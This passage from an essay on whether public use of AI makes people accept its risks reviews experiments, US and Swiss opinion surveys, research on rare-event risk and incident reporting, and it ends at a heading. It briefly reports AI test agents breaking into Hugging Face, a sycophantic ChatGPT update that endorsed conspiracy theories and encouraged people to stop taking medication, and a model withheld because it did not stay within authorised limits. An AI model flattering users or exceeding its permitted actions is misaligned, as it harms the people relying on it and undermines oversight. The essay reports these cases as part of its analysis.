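People who used ChatGPT daily for a month, but only for impersonal things, became no more willing to confide in it. This fits Margalit and Raviv's third explanation, that people apply what they learn only to similar cases. If that month did not make people more willing to tell the same chatbot about a divorce, there is little reason to expect it to change their opinion of algorithms that decide on parole.

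One weakness of the trial is that its analysis included fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Those who kept up a daily chatbot exercise for a month were probably the ones who minded it least.

None of this measures views on policy. Neither does *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which assigned people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for three weeks and studied their social lives and attachment to the chatbot. Newer work on policy is under way. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment planned for June 2026, will measure support for AI regulation, but its participants will watch videos and read information, so it will test the effect of being told about AI rather than of using it. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, by Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, comes closer to step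 4 by examining how people weigh expert forecasts against their own encounters with AI when they think about social policy.

### Judging a tool and judging a policy

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments disappears once it is clear what each of them asked, and when.

| Experiment | Contact with AI | Opinion measured | Latest measurement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and Raviv | An algorithm assigns a job | Algorithms in government decisions | 4–7 days later | None |
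| Haslberger and colleagues | ChatGPT helps with three tasks | AI in general and limits on it | Same session | Warmer, less wish for limits |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT helps with one task | AI's effect on one's occupation, and AI overall | Two months later | More worry and more hope, gone in two weeks |
| Shi and colleagues, long trial | Daily talks with ChatGPT | Whether to confide in AI | Day 28 | More willing, unless the talks were impersonal |

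One difference is that ChatGPT saved people effort, while the algorithmic boss only evaluated them. But pleasant treatment cannot be the whole explanation, because workers whom the algorithm picked for the better job did not view AI in government more positively either. Their views had not changed even on the day of the job, so a fading effect does not explain this result.

Whether using AI changes a person's views of it probably depends most on what the person is asked about. Suppose a nurse finds that a chatbot writes good discharge letters, and her hospital then proposes to let an algorithm decide which patients get a bed. To judge the proposal, she needs to know how often the algorithm is wrong, who answers for its mistakes and whether a patient can appeal. She can't learn any of this from using the chatbot for letters, so she can consistently be delighted with it and oppose the policy.

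The British experiment seems to contradict this, since using a tool did change people's answers about government limits. But the question was about limiting "some forms of AI" without saying which, so people who had just used ChatGPT may well have thought of ChatGPT. Margalit and Raviv asked about specific decisions and their consequences, which made it less likely that people's feelings about a product would affect their answers about policy.

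So step 4 holds weakly for individuals. Using a chatbot tends to make people like it, and can briefly make them less worried about AI in general. Only the British experiment comes close to measuring whether people accept AI's risks, and no one knows whether its effect lasted the week. To test this properly, researchers would need to give a random group of non-users a current system for several months, then ask them and a comparison group about specific dangers, such as a chatbot that helps criminals attack a hospital, and what the government should do about them.

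Testing whether using AI changes people's views of it gets harder every year, because more people already use it. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the share of the comparison group who used ChatGPT at work rose from 18% to 27% between the two follow-up surveys, without encouragement from the researchers. The people who still don't use AI are increasingly those who have decided against it, so researchers who give them a chatbot may learn little about how using one changed other people's opinions.

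## Has mass use made the public more accepting?

The experiments tested step 4 on individuals, mostly for a few hours or weeks, but the argument for wide release depends on the public as a whole coming to accept AI's reasonable risks as more people use it. The United States is a good place to check this, because several polling organisations have repeatedly asked Americans the same questions as use has spread.

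AI use spread quickly. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of American adults had used AI to research a topic by March 2026, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Daily use at work rose from 4% of employees in 2023 to 15% in 2026, according to Gallup figures in Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*, a post on a software developer's blog.

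### What repeated surveys found

Pew Research Center has the longest series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Gallup asks the same about AI in general in its yearly survey with Bentley University, but lets people answer that the good and harm are equal (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asks what effect people expect AI to have on the country over the next ten years (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

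| Survey | Latest sample | Negative answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 52% (2023) | 52% |
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 adults, March 2026 | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% |
| Bentley-Gallup | 3,270 adults, May 2026 | More harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Annenberg | 1,320 adult citizens, June–July 2026 | Negative effect on the country | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% |

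None of these series shows the public clearly becoming more positive about AI over the full period it covers. Annenberg's three-point drop could be due to chance. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more excited than concerned halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

The series also differ on when opinion worsened. In Pew's series, nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and came with a short definition, as Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. This change in wording is unlikely to explain the jump, since the figures for 2021 and 2022 are almost identical.

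In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, public opinion of AI improved for two years, then fell almost back to where it started in a single year. Use of AI rose throughout, so it cannot explain both the improvement and the reversal.

Quinnipiac's figures suggest that some people formed an opinion of AI for the first time. The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4, from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell by 7. Most of the new critics may therefore have been people who previously had no view, but Quinnipiac called different people each time, so its polls can't show how individuals changed their minds.

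Roser compared five surveys of randomly recruited people and found that the results depended heavily on which answers people could choose. Pew's and Gallup's surveys offered a middle answer, which many people chose, and only 9% were positive. Quinnipiac's survey had no middle answer, and 34% were positive. The gap between 9% and 34% is therefore not evidence that opinion changed. All five surveys still found more people negative than positive.

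### Users and non-users

Within any one survey, people who use AI are less pessimistic about it. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and other characteristics. Having heard a lot about AI made no such difference.

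The Danish panel showed that people who take up AI tend to view it more favorably before they use it, so this is weaker support for step 4 than it appears.

Even if using AI caused the whole gap in pessimism between people who never use it and heavy users (54 − 29 = 25 points), wider use would not move national opinion much. Research use grew by 14 percentage points in Quinnipiac's survey. If that 14% of adults had all gone from never using AI to using it heavily, national pessimism would have fallen by 0.14 × 25 = 3.5 points. Quinnipiac's own measure of pessimism rose by 11 points over that year. The comparison is rough because the two surveys define use and opinion differently, but it shows how using AI could reduce pessimism while other influences raised it by more.

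The Annenberg researchers found that heavy users' optimism does not extend to privacy or jobs, and heavy users oppose a local data centre almost as often as non-users do.

### Good for me, bad for society

In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 American adults by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 42% called AI good for society and 50% called it good for them personally (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

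Other pollsters find a similar gap. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which voters who thought AI hurts job creation outnumbered those who thought it helps by 35 points. For people's daily lives, the difference was only 5 points.

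One reason for the gap is that a user gets the benefit of AI while other people may bear the harm. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech article from iDNES.cz that draws on *The Washington Post*, describes a 33-year-old woman in Missouri who sought AI's help in a legal dispute over her housing and found it very useful. She had also felt deceived by other people's AI-generated videos, which she had mistaken for real ones.

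People can also judge AI's effects on their own lives from experience, such as whether a chatbot improved a letter, but they mostly rely on news and conversation to judge its effects on schools or elections. Margalit and Raviv's experiment fits this explanation, because reading comments about AI changed workers' views on policy, while being managed by an algorithm did not.

Some people may expect misfortune to happen to others rather than to them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people worried that it would make their own job obsolete. Both answers can be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers would keep theirs.

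In the October poll, 49% of Americans said AI was bad for them personally, and five times as many called it "extremely bad" for them as "extremely good".

### Why the young have become more pessimistic

Americans under 30 used to be the least worried about AI. In Pew's 2021 survey, 31% of them were more concerned than excited, compared with 43% of people aged 65 and over. By June 2026 the figure for the under-30s had risen to 55%, higher than for any age group except the oldest. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

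Lack of familiarity with AI does not explain young adults' pessimism. In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% of Generation Z, defined here as adults born from 1997 to 2008, said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 45% of all adults. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots and are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as help it. Some of their pessimism may therefore come from using AI.

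Work is another likely cause. Pew's figures allow a comparison between how each age group's concern changed from 2024 to 2026 and how its expectation of job losses changed:

| Age | More concerned than excited | Expect AI to mean fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +16 points | +12 points |
| 30–49 | +4 | +8 |
| 50–64 | −9 | +3 |
| 65 and over | 0 | +5 |

The age group whose expectations about jobs worsened most also became much more concerned about AI, which would make sense if fear of unemployment drove the change. But four groups are too few to show that it did, and people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned about AI while expecting more job losses.

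Polls disagree on whether young people expect more job losses than older people. Quinnipiac found that they do, with 81% of Generation Z predicting fewer jobs, but it divided 1,397 people into five generations, so its result for any one of them is uncertain. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May 2026 and found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to predict fewer jobs. Pew found the under-30s about level with the middle-aged. Young people's pessimism about jobs has grown fast, by 12 points in two years according to Pew and 13 points in one year according to Gallup.

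Young people have also lost confidence in the companies that use AI. Gallup found that in one year, the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. For those starting a career, this distrust is connected to worry about finding work, because the same businesses will decide whether to hire them.

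### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

American polls mostly ask about AI in general. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked Swiss adults about seven specific decisions, such as granting a loan, choosing job applicants to interview, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner. For each one, people rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide and said how much control a human should have.

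The researchers surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it launched. Across the seven decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%, and the share of answers that only a human should decide rose from 18% to 26%. Average acceptance fell significantly for four or five of the seven decisions (the paper gives both numbers).

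By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT and 15% used it regularly. The study cannot show whether trying it made people less accepting of AI. The researchers compared the averages of two separate samples, matched to the Swiss population, and do not appear to have interviewed the same people twice. They also asked about ChatGPT only in the second survey. Acceptance might have fallen among users, among non-users who had read about AI's failures, or among both.

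Baumann and colleagues make no causal claim. They suspect the media played a part, because the share of Swiss news that mentioned AI roughly tripled. They also found that people with university degrees kept fairly stable views while people with less education became more critical. If graduates also used ChatGPT the most, the decline may have come mainly from people with little experience of it, but this is a guess that only a study following the same people over time could confirm.

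The study does show that the spread of chatbots did not make the Swiss more willing to let AI decide about loans or prisoners.

### Countries, governments and parties

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. This may be because people in some of those countries have more experience of AI. In a fast-growing economy, they may also expect a new technology to bring them a better job rather than take the one they have. Or they may trust their government to keep AI under control.

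National averages are weak evidence for choosing between these explanations, because countries differ in all three respects at once, and also in what their newspapers write about AI. The American figures at least count against experience as the main explanation, since widespread use has not made Americans relaxed about AI.

Comparisons within a country hold more factors constant. French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss share a federal government and a national economy, yet Baumann and colleagues found French speakers less accepting of AI. National growth and trust in the federal authorities cannot easily explain this difference, unless the two groups experience them very differently. The researchers suggest that the two groups' news media may have presented AI differently.

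In the United States, opinion has shifted with the party in power. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI. By 2025 the parties were level. In June 2026, according to Roser, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned. The gap between the parties had shifted by about 22 points since 2023, while the national total was 52% in both 2023 and 2026.

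The Washington Times (2026) links a similar split in views of AI companies to the arrival of a pro-AI administration that has loosened federal oversight. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had also come to doubt more than Republicans did that the government could regulate AI.

Lack of contact with AI does not explain the Democrats' worry, since 41% of employed Democrats in Quinnipiac's poll used AI in their jobs, compared with 33% of employed Republicans. It seems more likely that people worry less when they trust the government in charge of AI. Trust in government therefore has the best support of the three explanations, although the evidence is correlational and comes from one country. The growth explanation has not been tested.

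As Democrats became more concerned about AI, Republicans became less concerned. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so partisanship explains who is worried better than it explains how many people are worried.

### Jobs, incidents and warnings

Fear of unemployment fits the recent decline in approval better. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026, and from 73% to 79% in Gallup's between 2025 and 2026. General opinion of AI worsened in both surveys over the same period. In Pew's surveys, however, the share expecting job losses rose by 7 points in two years while overall concern rose by only 1 point, so the two do not always move together.

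People did not have to lose a job to AI to become worried, because employers were publicly blaming it for job cuts. Tech Trenches cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for 121,401 announced cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about one in five. Total announced cuts were down 44% on the year before. Employers may have been using AI as an excuse, but their announcements would still have given readers reason to worry.

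The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain most of the decline. Quinnipiac, Gallup and Pew had finished their surveys by the end of June. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September warnings from AI company leaders drew wide attention.

Polls taken afterwards show alarm. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a survey from late September. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast. In the October ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger in the published results. All these surveys followed both the incidents and the warnings, so they cannot separate the effects of the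 two. To do that, a pollster would need to have asked the same question in June, August and October.

Another explanation is that people object less to the technology than to who controls it. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% did not know enough to say. The share saying no was 64% among those who felt they knew a great deal about AI and 29% among those who felt they knew hardly anything.

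Nearly everyone with an opinion said AI's developers did not represent them, however much they knew. People who knew more were more likely to have an opinion, and slightly more of them felt represented (9% compared with 1%), so the finding does not prove that knowledge turns people against developers. It still matters for legitimacy, because only one person in twenty thinks AI's developers represent them, and these are the people whose permission a company claims when it says the public has agreed to its risks.

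Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a similar shift. When asked to describe their feelings about AI in their own words, 10% of voters said they were afraid or that it was dangerous, down from 16% in 2023. But voters now consider large technology companies a greater threat to the country than big government. People may be getting used to AI while losing trust in the companies that own it.

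### Disapproval and informed judgement

The prediction that use brings approval has failed in the United States, where AI use spread for several years without a rise in approval. A developer therefore cannot defend a release by promising that people will approve once they have tried the product. The experiments and the Annenberg figures suggest that using AI may still make individuals slightly more favourable than they would otherwise have been, but job fears, politics and distrust of companies can easily outweigh this effect.

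Falling approval does not refute the claim that use brings informed judgement. If that claim is right, people will understand AI better, but they won't necessarily like it more. For example, a tenant who discovers that her chatbot invented a court case ought to trust it less. According to step 4, people will refuse some risks and accept others.

Americans distinguish between uses of AI. In the Annenberg survey, people who expected it to help medical research outnumbered those who expected harm by 41 percentage points, while those who expected it to harm privacy outnumbered those who expected it to help by 63 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Fear alone does not explain these answers, but people could have reached all of them by reading the news, without using a chatbot.

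If the public's judgement is informed, its disapproval is a problem for step 5. If a developer may impose risks because people have knowingly accepted them, then by the same reasoning it may not impose risks they have knowingly refused.

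## Does use teach people which risks AI carries?

Step 3 of the argument for wide release is that people who encounter AI become aware of its benefits and risks. Whether they do depends on which dangers they can notice while using a chatbot. The polls cannot settle this, because liking or disliking AI doesn't show how much someone knows about its dangers.

A pupil who writes her essays with an AI model may notice within a week that it makes up quotations. But she can't find out how well she would have learned to write on her own, and she can't tell from her essays whether the same model could help a criminal plan an attack on a hospital.

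### The faults people notice

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, studied which dangers people think of. In August 2025 they showed 960 Americans, 93% of whom used generative AI, short scenes about a fictional chatbot. Half the scenes described only what someone wanted from the chatbot, such as a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and participants said what could go wrong. The other half also described a failure, and participants judged how likely it was.

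When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 28% of their answers were about poor output and 27% were about made-up information. They rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect training data. Users see a chatbot's answers to them, but not where its training data came from or what other people ask it to do.

People who didn't use AI mentioned data collection more often than users did, which is the opposite of what step 3 predicts. But only about 60 participants were non-users, and some of them may avoid AI because they object to how developers collect data. Participants may also have been more aware of malicious use than their answers showed, because most scenes had them imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves committing a crime.

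Small faults can still warn people about serious ones. One participant had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so for the friend with the allergy, because AI makes mistakes and one here could be fatal. Step 3 works as intended in this case because the harmless mistake and the deadly one have the same cause. But an attack on a hospital would require the model to work well, so a user who keeps catching its errors might even conclude that it is too incompetent to be dangerous.

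Participants had learned about some risks in ways other than using AI. When they explained their views of AI's overall impact, 12% of answers mentioned environmental harm, which users can't observe by typing a question. Li and colleagues suggest that media coverage may have raised awareness of it. Job losses came up in 13% of answers, and a loss of creativity or critical thinking in 10%. People may notice these slower effects in their own lives, but they can't easily tell how much AI contributed to them.

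### How people judge rare events from experience

People may underestimate a rare danger even when it can show up in ordinary use. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between gambles for small amounts of money. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others pressed two unlabelled buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid, then chose one to play for real.

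In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average (an expected loss of 3.2 points). Of those who had read the probabilities, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. People who learned from experience chose as if rare events mattered less than their probability warranted, while people who read descriptions chose as if rare events mattered more.

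This is partly because the students stopped early, typically after 15 presses in total. If a button produces a heavy loss one time in ten, someone who presses it seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing that loss. On average across the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem above, all 12 students who had seen the heavy loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

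The students also relied more on recent outcomes. What they saw in the second half of their presses predicted 75% of their choices, and what they saw in the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent ones, so it can have too little influence even on someone with long experience.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is psychological. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attribute the gap to sampling error and think the students mostly reasoned well from samples that happened to contain too few rare events. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error does not explain the whole effect. Under either explanation, someone who has used a chatbot for a year without trouble may be too relaxed about it. A larger sample should solve the problem if sampling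 error is the only cause, but people who rely on recent events may still neglect a danger that appears in their own records.

The experiment counted any event with a probability of up to 20% as rare, and its rarest event had a probability of 2.5%. Many important AI dangers are far less frequent, so users would learn even less about them from their own experience.

### One user and a million users

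Suppose a chatbot has a dangerous fault that appears at random, once in 10,000 sessions. Someone who uses it three times a day has about 1,000 sessions in a year. Her chance of never seeing the fault that year is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

A million such people have a billion sessions between them, so they meet the fault about 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100,000 times. About 95,000 of them see it at least once, but most could truthfully say that the chatbot had never done anything dangerous.

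None of these people could estimate the rate correctly from their own experience. Those who never saw the fault would put its rate at zero, while those who saw it once would put it at one in 1,000, which is ten times too high. Experience would therefore leave most users too confident and a minority too alarmed, even if everyone reasoned carefully from what they had seen.

The million users' combined record would give a good estimate, but it has the same weakness when the danger is much rarer. Imagine a disaster that occurs on average once in 10 billion sessions:

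| Danger | One user, 1,000 sessions | A million users, a billion sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, once in 10,000 sessions | 90% chance of seeing none | About 100,000 cases |
| Disaster, once in 10 billion sessions | Almost certain to see none | 90% chance of seeing none |

The whole group is now as unlikely to detect the disaster as one user was to detect the fault. A billion sessions without a disaster rule out much higher disaster rates, but only for the model the group used.

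### Pooling people's reports

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a way to combine what separate users see. Their system has three parts:

- People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences that they think were harmful.
- An administrator combines the reports over time to find patterns in how the system behaves.
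- When a pattern meets a certain condition, the administrator acts, for example by investigating further or returning to an earlier version.

If 1% of the cases in the example above led to a report, the administrator would receive 1,000 reports of a fault that most users had never seen. To estimate how often the fault occurs, she would also need to know how many sessions there had been and how often people who see it report it.

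The model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the United States, where officials look for side effects that people report unusually often. When COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Only a later analysis of the combined reports made it clear that the added risk was largely confined to younger men, which a doctor could not have discovered by examining one patient.

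Social media sometimes serves the same purpose informally. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with them too readily. The model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In this case, users and OpenAI both learned from wide release about a danger that the company's tests had missed.

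Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no comparably decisive response from OpenAI. They suspect that this problem was harder to fix, and that separate personal stories put less pressure on a company than thousands of similar complaints. The sycophantic answers were also funny or shocking enough to spread, but some serious faults are not.

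Someone has to look for patterns in complaints as well as collect them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no case in which the collected complaints led to further enforcement or new legislation, although academics have found troubling trends in them.

A reporting system could be run by the AI's developer, a regulator or a charity. The developer knows its product best and can change it quickly, but it may ignore unwelcome reports. A regulator or charity can apply outside pressure but would know less about the product. In 2026 Dai and colleagues knew of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

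Reporting could also include non-users, such as the relatives of someone with delusions or a patient whose doctor takes notes with AI. But people can report only what they notice. If a chatbot invents a plausible dose for a medicine and the user believes it, she has nothing to report until someone falls ill. A slow loss of writing skill may never feel like an incident.

### Knowing less and using more

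Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who know less about AI tend to use it more. This is the reverse of what we would expect if using AI taught people how it works. The researchers measured AI literacy by testing what people know, such as how AI works and where companies use it, because people may misjudge their own knowledge.

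In one study, 401 Americans took a 17-question test and said how often they had used tools such as chatbots and image generators in the past six months. Those who answered fewer questions correctly reported using AI more. In another, 234 students answered 25 questions and then rated how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments, on a five-point scale from not at all to completely. For every ten more correct answers, the rating was half a point lower on average.

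Most people would not have predicted this, since about two-thirds to three-quarters of respondents in four polls expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

Tully and colleagues think AI seems more magical to people who don't know that it works by matching patterns, especially when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as telling whether a joke is funny. For tasks that seem to need only logic or calculation, the relationship reversed, and people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

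These results are correlations, so using AI may still teach people something. The people who know least about AI may be the most drawn to it, and may still know less than others even after learning from it. The tests also covered technical knowledge more than particular dangers, and someone can know that chatbots invent court cases without knowing what an algorithm is. The results do show that frequent use is a poor sign of understanding.

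In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy were more ready to adopt AI, even though they rated it as less capable and feared its effect on humanity more. A developer who infers from their use that they have weighed the risks and accepted them would be wrong about many of them.

The research also suggests that companies have a reason to leave customers uninformed. Tully and colleagues warn that explaining AI may make it less appealing and suggest firms may gain by marketing to people who know less. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) adds that stressing AI's "magic" can encourage adoption but may lead people to overestimate what it can do. Wide release may therefore spread AI fastest among the people who understand it least, unless someone other than the seller explains it to them.

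### When information divides people

Better information could fill the gaps that experience leaves, but people given the same information may still disagree about the risk. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), using the example of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules.

Few Americans knew much about nanotechnology at the time, but 81% of those who had heard at least something about it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Many observers inferred that support would grow as the public learned more. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), which reports the experiment, calls this the "familiarity hypothesis". It closely resembles the argument for releasing AI widely.

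In December 2006 the researchers surveyed about 1,850 Americans. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition. The other 350 also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medical treatments, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then compared the benefits with the risks on a four-point scale, where a higher score meant a more favourable view.

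Reading the same two paragraphs of extra information affected people differently depending on their values, though the average score barely changed, from 2.66 without the information to 2.65 with it. Those who valued individual freedom and accepted social hierarchy became more favourable, scoring 2.65 without it and 2.81 with it. Those who valued equality and collective responsibility became less favourable, scoring 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it.

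The survey also suggested why people who knew about nanotechnology had been more favourable towards it all along. They worried less about many other things, including mad cow disease and the internet, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) quotes Kahan's explanation that technology enthusiasts tend to learn about new technologies before others do. Early users of AI may likewise have approved of it before they used it, as they did in the Danish survey.

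The shifts were small, and participants read two paragraphs rather than using a product. Kahan and colleagues also asked people how they weighed the risks but did not test whether they had learned the facts. Both groups may have become equally aware of the dangers and still disagreed about whether the benefits were worth them. That would support step 3 but create a problem for step 4. Margalit and Raviv moved opinion of AI in one direction with one-sided comments, but an honest account of both sides may leave the public just as divided about which risks are reasonable.

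### The models the public does not meet

People generally use the version of an AI model that its developer has judged fit for release, with safeguards such as filters and training to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who asks a chatbot with these safeguards how to break into a hospital's computers gets a refusal. She may infer that the developer sees a danger, but she doesn't learn what the model could have done without the safeguards. Ordinary users therefore learn less about a danger when the safeguards against it work better.

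Developers also test models that the public has never used. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra that October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Even experienced users of OpenAI's other models could learn this only by reading about it, as with the break-in at Hugging Face.

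Holding the model back may well have been right, but it reveals a problem with the argument for learning by use. The public gains little experience of the dangers it is supposed to judge if a developer releases only what it considers safe, but when the developer releases a dangerous model so that people can learn from it, the stakes are no longer low. Publishing the results of internal tests would avoid both problems, but the public would then rely on information from the developer or an independent tester rather than on direct experience.

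### Where the fear for human survival comes from

Most Americans worry about a danger none of them has met while using AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% in all. Quinnipiac did not ask how likely they thought such a threat was, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably have said she was very concerned.

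Using chatbots probably didn't teach people this, since it had the opposite effect in the British experiment. Pew asked about AI in daily life, not about survival, but its 2021 result shows that people were uneasy about AI before it came into mass use.

People more likely picked up the fear from news reports, films, conversation and public warnings from researchers and company leaders. None of the autumn polls, including Quinnipiac's, can separate the effect of those warnings from the effect of the summer's incidents.

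So the public can become aware of a risk without experiencing it, and wide release was not necessary for that awareness. A defender of wide release could reply that the fear is exaggerated. Tully and colleagues found more fear among people who knew less about AI, and students in Hertwig's study gave rare events too much weight when they had only read about them. On this view, experience would reduce people's fears to a more accurate level.

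Using AI might make people calmer about its risks, but nobody can check whether it would make their judgments more accurate. Hertwig and colleagues knew how often each button in their experiment produced a heavy loss, so they could tell which students were giving that loss too little weight. Nobody knows the probability that a future AI system will threaten human survival, and users can't learn it from another thousand uneventful sessions with a current system.

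## What happens when citizens are given a say?

Besides using a technology, citizens can question its makers, hear from its critics, and then give advice or make a decision. Organisers describe very different exercises of this kind as democratic, but readers can distinguish them by asking who had to act on the result.

### Advice and power

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to educate or "cure" citizens without giving them any influence. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), citizens may receive information and give their views, but officials can still ignore them. Citizens share real power only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control). *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ladder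 to AI and places people who merely use AI services on the lowest tier, because they can usually influence those services only through an optional feedback form.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale made for AI, the Democracy Levels. It measures how much power an authority, such as a company, has handed to a democratic process. Their example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people:

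| Level | Who decides on the rules |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes them alone. |
| L1 | Citizens make recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes. |
| L2 | Citizens write the rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. |
| L3 | Citizens write the rules, and the company must adopt them if they are feasible. |
| L4 | As L3, and the process starts automatically under a set condition, such as the release of a new model. |
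| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place. |

A higher level is not always better, because a binding process commits the company to a bad decision if the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for giving up power is strongest when a decision substantially affects third parties who cannot easily opt out. A tenant who receives a legal claim written by a chatbot is one such third party.

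A body can also have power without representing the public. Meta did not design its Oversight Board to represent the public, but Ovadya and colleagues place the board's rulings on individual posts at L4 because they bind the company. They place its broader policy advice at L1.

### The Cambridge DNA board

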